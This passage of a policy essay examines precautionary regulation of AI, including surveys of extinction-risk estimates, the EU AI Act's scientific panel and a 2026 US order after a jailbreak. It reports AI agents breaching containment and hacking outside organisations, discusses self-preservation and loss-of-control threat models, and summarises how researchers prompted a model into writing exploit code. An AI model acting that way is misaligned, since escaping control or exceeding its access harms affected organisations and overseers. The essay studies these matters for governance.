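One case cannot show how often such warnings are right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected fourteen cases, including BSE, in which governments had early warnings and failed to prevent harm. The first warning about asbestos, for example, came in 1898. In most cases, misplaced certainty that there was no danger helped delay action.

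The editors chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists by then understood well enough to judge how governments had responded. This is a sensible way to study why governments ignore warnings, but it cannot show what share of warnings prove correct, because a false alarm would not have become a well-known hazard. The editors did invite industry to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

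Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap for the agency's second review, in 2013. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called a false alarm or over-regulation, and found 88. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", which they define as 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. Counting the verdicts in their list gives these totals.

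| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulation | 11 | Measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms were the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions.

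Only four false alarms is a strikingly low number, because most of the examples came from critics of regulation, which tilted the search towards finding them. But the definitions also keep the number low. Showing that something is harmless is difficult, so many of the 32 undecided cases may never meet the standard for a false alarm. A risk can also be classed as real even if regulating it was not worth the cost. Acid rain was classed as real because it had damaged some sensitive forests, whereas critics had mainly said that it posed little threat overall. The authors admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They list BSE itself as undecided, although the agency's first review had treated it as a missed warning.

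The 11 unregulated cases matter most for the argument about minorities. Hansen and Tickner exclude them because no government acted, which is reasonable when counting regulators' past mistakes. But a regulator that followed the five-step argument might have acted on some of them, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticizes scientists for waiting for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. If so, weak warnings seldom led to regulation, and we would expect few false alarms. The count comes from a system that required strong evidence, so it cannot predict how many false alarms a lower standard would produce.

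Neither review recorded whether each warning came from a minority of experts. To measure how often credible minorities are right, researchers would have to list those minorities' warnings when they are made and follow all of them, including the ones people later forget.

### Steps short of a ban

A regulator has options between ignoring a minority and banning the technology. The premise about cost applies to each measure separately, so a warning too weak to justify one measure may easily justify another. Slaughtering the British herd would have cost 8,000 to 10,000 times as much as destroying the cattle that were visibly sick in 1987 and early 1988. Slaughtering the herd would have removed more of the risk, but it needed much better evidence.

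Studying a risk and disclosing it usually require the least justification. The agriculture ministry could have told outside scientists about BSE in 1986, or examined a random sample of slaughtered cattle to see how many carried it. Britain did not do such a survey until 1999. Researchers began feeding scrapie-infected material to cattle only in 1996, to test the reassuring theory that BSE came from sheep. Even an official who thought Lacey was almost certainly wrong had good reason to want those results.

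Von Schomberg lists monitoring, labelling, traceability and limited licences as options between study and a ban. He points out that a complete ban may prevent people from learning whether the danger is real. In 1978, US officials took an intermediate measure on nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat but can form cancer-causing compounds. They required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar substance that blocks the harmful reaction. The US government also required a warning label for saccharin, which had caused bladder cancer in rats. Consumers could still buy saccharin in the years before scientists found that the mechanism behind those cancers did not apply to people.

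Officials can also use smaller steps to avoid larger ones. Hansen and Tickner say that research should accompany measures to reduce a risk, not replace them. An official who orders a study should therefore state in advance what result would lead to a restriction, and by when. The British ministry worried instead that each small measure would lead to demands for another. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone think it could have avoided this by admitting that some risk remained and explaining why removing it would cost too much.

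Graded measures work less well when the harm could be sudden and irreversible. Monitoring would help little if a released microbe had spread beyond recovery before anyone detected it. The regulator can still require laboratory studies first, but it eventually has to allow the release or forbid it. If forbidding it means giving up something valuable, the minority needs stronger evidence than it would to justify a survey or a label.

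## What surveys of AI extinction risk have measured

The second premise of the five-step argument is that some qualified experts see a non-negligible chance of catastrophe. For AI, the evidence for this comes mostly from surveys, whose headline figures for this century range from 0.38 percent to 25 percent. The experts do disagree, but the surveys also differed in their respondents and in the outcomes they covered, and one of the largest did not collect probability estimates.

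### The 2026 results

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate forecasts rather than their knowledge of the subject.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's estimates of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. The panel gave its estimates between 19 May and 10 June 2026 for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe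 by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the rapid one. The figures were 1 and 5 percent by 2050, and 0.08 and 1 percent by 2030.

The 2 and 10 percent figures each assume a particular scenario, so an overall estimate would also depend on how likely each scenario is. Someone who gave the rapid scenario a one-in-four chance and treated every other future as slow would estimate about 4 percent by 2100. The panel probably thought rapid progress less likely than not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), on the previous round of questions, reports that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence around 2050, if it arrives this century. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost.

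In a February 2026 survey, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave much higher estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The question did not mention AI, so extinction from a nuclear war or a pandemic would also count, though AI was the summit's main concern.

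Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about disasters nearer and smaller than extinction. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers over several rounds. The 272 participants considered 24 kinds of AI risk. Harm counted as "catastrophic" if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. For 18 of these risks, participants put the average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 10 percent or more, assuming nobody took extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

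### Asking researchers what worries them most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 researchers, randomly selected from those with AI papers in an online preprint archive, and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey did not ask for a probability. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand.

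Only 3.4 percent of respondents named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). In a post for the research programme Responsible AI UK titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not".

The data don't support a conclusion this strong. A researcher may think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Views also varied so widely that the most common worry was only about three times as common as existential risk. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately, although both can describe the same fear. Adding both to existential risk would bring the total to at most 8.4 percent, since one answer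 could fall into several categories. The survey does show that few researchers consider extinction the most pressing problem with AI, which is useful for deciding what regulators should work on first.

### The 2023 authors' survey and the 2022 tournament

The best-known probability comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. The 2,778 who answered were 15 percent of those with working email addresses. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

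AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them by December 2026. Newer studies still use the 2023 results as the benchmark.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists spent several months trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The table compares these surveys.

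| Survey | Who answered, and how the organisers chose them | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, May–June 2026 | AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists on a standing panel | AI directly causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Existential-risk summit, February 2026 | 59 attendees who agreed to publication | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median 25% |
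| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
| UCL survey, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints, from a random selection | None; asked for one top worry | None | 3% named existential risk |
| AI authors' survey, October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six leading venues, all of whom the organisers tried to contact | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None in the main version | Median 5% |
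| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risks, and 15 general specialists in existential risk | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts, 4.75% for general specialists |

### Different outcomes, different numbers

The outcomes in the table differ in kind as well as severity. People could permanently lose control of their future without anyone dying, or keep or regain control after a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. One summit respondent put the probability of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Others said they would not count AI systems running the world according to human values as disempowerment.

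The tournament's participants also estimated the chance of AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, and their answers show how much the choice of outcome matters. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent for extinction and about 2 percent for this catastrophe, while the experts' medians were 3 and 12 percent. The experts' 12 percent is close to the 2026 panel's 10 percent for rapid progress. A reader who compared the panel's 10 percent with the tournament's 3 percent might conclude that experts had become much more worried since 2022, but much of the difference may arise because the two questions ask about different outcomes.

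Surveys can also produce different estimates when their questions look similar. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 15 percent chance by 2031. The Delphi participants gave 21.5 percent by 2030 for a single type of risk, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harm and reported means instead of medians, so the two results may be less contradictory than they would look to an official who saw only the headlines.

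### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigned each of the AI authors one of three versions of the extinction question, and the preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for each. The main version asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, without a deadline, and the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5 percent and lowered the mean to 14.4 percent. Asking instead about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" raised the median to 10 percent and the mean to 19.4 percent.

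The probabilities in the last result are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the group that answered the narrower question gave higher numbers. With samples of 661 and 1,321 people, chance would produce a gap that large between the means less than 1% of the time. A likely explanation is that naming a specific danger makes it easier to imagine.

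Other questions in the survey had larger problems of this kind. The combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50 percent for machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

A separate study by the tournament's organisers found an even larger effect: college graduates' estimates of AI extinction risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the organisers asked. The lower estimates came from people who first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". This suggests that some people who write "5 percent" mean only that extinction is unlikely.

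Grace doubts that this explains the AI authors' answers. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and those who had thought most about the subject gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. These are good reasons to think that many AI researchers see more than a remote risk, but they do not show that a respondent who wrote 5 percent could distinguish that risk from 2 percent. A regulator's decision may depend on that difference.

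### Who answers, and who does not

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk an adapted version of the question AI authors had answered more than two years earlier. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, about ten times the AI authors' figure. The slight change in the question and the passage of time may explain some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that people who attend such events are already worried. Selection also affects the summit's 25 percent, because people who think the risk is tiny rarely become leaders in the effort to reduce it. That figure therefore describes opinion within that effort and not among AI experts generally.

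A broad survey can have a similar bias if worried people are more likely to reply. In 2023, 85 percent of the researchers AI Impacts reached did not take part. AI Impacts tried to limit the problem by paying respondents $50 and describing the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people could have quit over the extinction questions. Grace also found the same median, 5 percent, among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which makes it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the result.

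Non-response could have made a minority view look like a majority view in the survey. Every respondent also estimated the chance of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. About 58 percent, or some 1,560 people, put it at 5 percent or more. Even if nobody who ignored the invitation would have given an estimate that high, those 1,560 would still be about 8 percent of the researchers contacted, all of whom had published at the field's leading venues.

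The UCL survey had a lower response rate than the AI authors' survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started. Dividing the 4,260 responses they analysed by the number of invitations gives 4.3 percent. They did not pay respondents, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Grace uses the lower figure to argue that the AI authors' survey had the stronger method. That is a fair point about who took part, but UCL asked about worries rather than probability, and a higher response rate would not have changed that.

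In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported 241 AI models' answers to the question asked of AI authors. The models should not count as 241 more experts, because they learned from much of the same text, probably including news reports about the earlier surveys, and their agreement therefore adds little independent evidence.

### Why experts disagree

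*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with some doctoral students, professional contacts and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with technical terms, but did not give probabilities.

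Respondents' beliefs fell into two groups. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Even so, 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

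The two groups also differed in what they knew. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that intelligent systems will pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of those who were not.

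Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, a regulator should give more weight to experts who know the safety literature, as the WTO's judges gave more weight to scientists who had studied the particular risk.

But fear of AI may instead lead people to read about instrumental convergence, since those who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to do so. People interested in safety may also have been more likely to reply to Field, who lists this among the study's limitations.

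The data give the first reading only modest support and do not settle the question. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at 0.23 with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Part of this correlation may come from a handful of safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else.

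Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The warnings might have had more effect if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, but five minutes of reading teaches little about a field. A better test would randomly assign sceptical researchers to a longer course on AI safety and record their views before and after.

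The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with some standard machine learning concepts. A sceptic could argue from this that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work. The two gaps in knowledge give regulators a reason to consult both kinds of expert and to ask each about the part of the argument they know.

### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, but some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In September 2025 its organisers compared them with events up to the middle of that year. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6 percent. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

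Neither group was clearly more accurate across all the questions whose deadlines had passed, including those on other subjects such as climate technology. People who feared AI forecast no better or worse than people who did not. The check therefore gives no reason to prefer either estimate, 0.38 percent or 3 percent.

The check does bear on one part of the risk estimates. The 2026 panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent after rapid AI progress and 2 percent after slow progress, so by their own reasoning, people who underestimate the speed of progress will probably underestimate the danger too. There are signs that this panel is also underestimating the speed. In April and May 2026, its median expert expected that the best AI model at the end of the year would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. On 8 May, the evaluation group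 METR reported a model that could already handle tasks of just over three hours. A regulator therefore has some reason to put more weight on the 10 percent estimate, and less on the 2 percent estimate, than the panel's own timelines suggest.

### Probabilities without a mechanism

An expert can answer "5 percent" without saying how AI would kill or disempower everyone. The AI authors' survey mentioned loss of control in one version of its question and otherwise left the cause open. Grace counts it as a limitation that nobody knows exactly which outcomes the respondents had in mind, and says that some wrote about dangers other than extinction.

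Without a mechanism, a regulator cannot divide the warning into steps and look for evidence on each, as it could with the engineered microbe. If two researchers both say 5 percent, one may be thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and the other of a system that escapes human control. Those dangers require different precautions, and a regulator can infer little about one from evidence against the other. Lucier's estimate of cancers from hormone-treated beef had a similar weakness, since nobody could follow how he had reached it, but he had at least named the hormone, the food and the disease.

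The survey of AI authors also asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Only one trait, taking actions to gain power, had a median below 50 percent. That trait is central to one of the main arguments that AI could cause extinction. Many respondents may therefore have doubted this step in the argument, or had a different route in mind when they gave their 5 percent, but the published medians are not enough to tell which.

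The newer studies collect more explanation from participants. The 2026 panel wrote down its reasons, and some members expected smaller disasters to lead governments to intervene before a tenth of humanity died. A regulator can examine that political claim separately from any claim about the technology. Saeri and colleagues divided the danger into 24 risks and collected reasons for each, but their participants could still imagine very different routes to the same threshold.

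### Whether policy should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that better surveys would not make the estimates reliable. They describe three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, which is worth using when the forecaster has a record on similar questions. No one has such a record for extinction, and scores on ordinary questions are weak evidence of whether someone can tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.01 percent one.

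They also raise the political objection that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, and that expressing an expert's intuition as a percentage does not make it such a reason. In the antibiotics cases, the EU court similarly required authorities to give scientific reasons for their decisions.

O'Donovan and colleagues share some of these doubts. They object that the survey of AI authors treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a single probability hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They also point out that the organisation that ran the survey focuses on existential risk. Its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have supported much of the work on that subject. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so the organisers have little reason to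 please anyone, and that much of this survey's money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. The organisers have published their questions and anonymised data, so critics can check the analysis.

Grace answers the charge that the numbers are guesses much as Price did, by saying that policymakers cannot avoid guessing. She adds that the survey disproved the common assumption that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously. She calls the figures rough estimates that should lead to more careful study, and does not ask governments to act on the exact numbers.

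Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Grace about what researchers' worry justifies. They do not deny that many researchers are worried, and Grace does not claim that the true risk is 5 percent. What the worry justifies depends partly on the precautionary measure. In the ten-expert example, the regulator would act if the risk was above 2 percent. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent would mean doing nothing and the AI authors' 5 percent would mean acting, so the regulator would have to choose between the surveys without a good way to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in that case. It is much weaker against a measure cheap enough to be worthwhile at a risk of 0.3 percent, because any of the medians in the table would justify adopting it.

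## Applying the tests to AI governance

Surveys of AI researchers have no legal force. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but no law attaches a consequence to that figure. The European Union comes closest to letting AI experts trigger action, because a panel of 60 specialists can vote to warn officials about a dangerous model. The United States has no equivalent panel. In June 2026 its government restricted two of the most advanced models after one company reported a way to bypass their safeguards.

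### The EU panel and its alerts

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places special duties on companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties with advice from a scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules.

The Commission chooses the members for renewable two-year terms and must try to include between one and three people from each EU country. Members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the panel's secretariat publishes their declarations of interests. Former employees can serve, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work for OpenAI. Most of the first 60 members are academics, according to the European Commission. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh,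 who has long studied existential risk, as chair.

The panel's formal warning is called a *qualified alert*. To issue one, the members need reason to suspect that a model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the Act's class of models with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for that class if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

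"Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than the evident and serious risk that the EU's court required Italy to show in the maize case. But the words "concrete" and "identifiable" exclude a general fear of AI. Even if every member put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, the panel could not issue an alert of the first kind without tying the danger to a particular model.

The number of members who must agree depends on what they want.

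| Members needed | What they can seek | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A hearing with outside parties | The panel's chair |
| 20 (one third) | Documents or information from a company | The AI Office, within two weeks |
| 31 (a majority) | A qualified alert, which may lead to an investigation | The AI Office, within two weeks |

A minority of the panel can therefore request information but cannot issue an alert, even if thirty members are convinced that a model is dangerous and they are only one vote short. The AI Office must tell the panel why if it refuses a request for information, but the regulation does not require it to explain closing an alert without acting. This seems the wrong way round. The EU's court might impose such a duty, since in the antibiotics cases it required authorities to answer a scientific committee before departing from its opinion.

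The regulation also does not require the panel to record dissent, although the secretariat must publish the panel's opinions, apart from confidential material. The panel may add its own rule on dissent, but it must agree its procedures with the secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run. EFSA's panels, by contrast, must record minority opinions.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from companies, evaluate their models and request changes. The Act requires more evidence for more severe measures. Suspicion is enough for an alert, but the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The strongest measures are fines and withdrawal of a model from the market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has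 36 staff.

These powers took effect a year after the companies' duties began. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during that year. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so for ten of the twelve months nobody could issue an alert.

The EU's AI Act faced its first enforcement test after an accident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By October the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

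The panel held a special meeting on 9 October and then helped to write the AI Office's questions to the two companies. The office asked for every instance in which a model had breached containment, and asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission doesn't mention an alert. Suggesting a question probably takes much less agreement than voting for an alert, so the panel's informal role may suit a minority of its members better than its formal one.

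### Other advisers, auditors and inspectors

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, describes disagreements among experts without settling them by vote. The January 2025 edition reports that some experts thought a loss of control over AI within several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. It makes no policy recommendations. It also doesn't give the number of experts who held each view, so a regulator can learn from it that a dispute exists but not how many experts are worried.

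The UN General Assembly has created a separate panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (September 2026), was about the Hugging Face break-in. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. This is a fair way to treat both kinds of minority. The panel's publicity is less restrained. It says the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling".

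Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and sits on the EU panel. He is well qualified for all three jobs, but if the three bodies agree about loss of control, a regulator should not count them as three independent opinions, because he has a role in each. Similarly, two former members of a UN food committee added little when they agreed with it about hormones.

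The newest arrangement in the United States is a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026. Under it, six AI companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later. The companies will choose their own auditors. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to standards that somebody else wrote and face penalties for ignoring them.

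The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The American nuclear regulator already stations inspectors at power plants. Evaluators on the premises could see test results before a company chose which to publish. But they might also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start.

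### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted partners doing defensive cybersecurity. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among those who raised concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

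On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. A US official confirmed the letter to reporters, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

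The government has not published its evidence. Most of what is known comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the danger, and from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers prompted Fable into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Moussouris told reporters that the researchers had used known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

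Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including small and older ones, and all eight produced the same exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. No published account shows that anyone had made this comparison before the order was issued. The evidence for the June order apparently had no control at all, whereas Séralini's rat study had a control group that was too small.

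Officials gave a partial answer. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Another source said that Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated when it could have fixed it or paused access. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) adds that reviewers at the National Security Agency shared Amazon's concern. The government may therefore have known more than Amazon's report contained. A regulator who suspects that attackers can immediately use a jailbreak also has a good reason to act before writing a full explanation.

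But it gave Anthropic very little explanation even in private. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The judges in the antibiotics cases would not have accepted this from an EU authority. American courts demanded reasons from the EPA over lead in petrol, but Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which courts usually review an agency's reasoning.

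Amazon's warning is more believable because the company stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly, but less so because it also sells AI models of its own. Other testers could have tried to repeat Amazon's result, so officials did not need to guess at its motives.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and quicker reports of misuse. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department got its expert assessment after it had imposed the controls. The department kept the right to reimpose them.

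### What a survey of experts can establish

The surveys of extinction risk have thousands of respondents and carefully published methods but, unlike the June order, are not supported by any test. Almost none of the reasoning for the order was published.

The respondents are qualified in machine learning, but many AI researchers have never studied how a system might escape human control. The WTO's judges gave weight to disagreement among scientists who had investigated the particular issue. A survey could report separately the answers of respondents who have published on the subject, though that group would over-represent people who chose the subject because it worried them.

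The reasoning behind an estimate is harder to supply. The WTO panel could have asked Lucier to explain his estimate of cancers from treated beef, but no single expert can explain the median of many experts' estimates. Some researchers have made a start by collecting written reasons along with probabilities, though these brief explanations are still not studies.

Independence is also difficult to check, because anonymity lets employees answer frankly but prevents them from publishing the declarations of interests that EU panel members publish. Organisers could partly solve this by publishing results by type of employer, without naming anyone.

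A survey's lack of official authority matters less, because a government may rely on someone else's assessment. Even the choice between a mean and a median is manageable if the organisers publish the individual answers.

So a survey can show that qualified people do not regard the safety of advanced AI as settled, which meets one part of a precautionary rule but not the others. Under the Rio wording, that is enough to stop a government from using uncertainty as its reason for delay. To take provisional measures under the second hormones ruling, a government would also need the scientists' reasons for doubt, which the surveys mostly lack. The surveys are therefore a good basis for commissioning a proper assessment, but not for ordering a company to withdraw a product.

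### Employees, campaigners and forecasters

An employee of an AI company is in much the same position as Fouchier, who knew his own laboratory better than any critic and depended on its funding. Employees know what a model did in tests that the company never published. Many also own shares that would lose value if a government stopped the company from selling its products, so when they warn of danger, they do so against their financial interest. They still have other motives, because calling a product extremely dangerous also makes it sound powerful, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more than their employer.

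A regulator does not have to determine which motive applies. It can ask employees for logs, test results and accounts of near misses, which others can check, and give much less weight to their long-term forecasts. This only works if employees are free to disclose this evidence, because outsiders cannot check what a company keeps confidential.

The WTO looks for experts who have studied the particular issue, and safety advocates usually meet that test better than anyone else. Many have spent years studying how AI systems might deceive or resist their operators. But they also tend to work for organisations that exist because of the danger, and would find it awkward to conclude that the danger is small. Like the two food scientists in the second hormones case, they can give evidence but should not act as neutral assessors of their own work.

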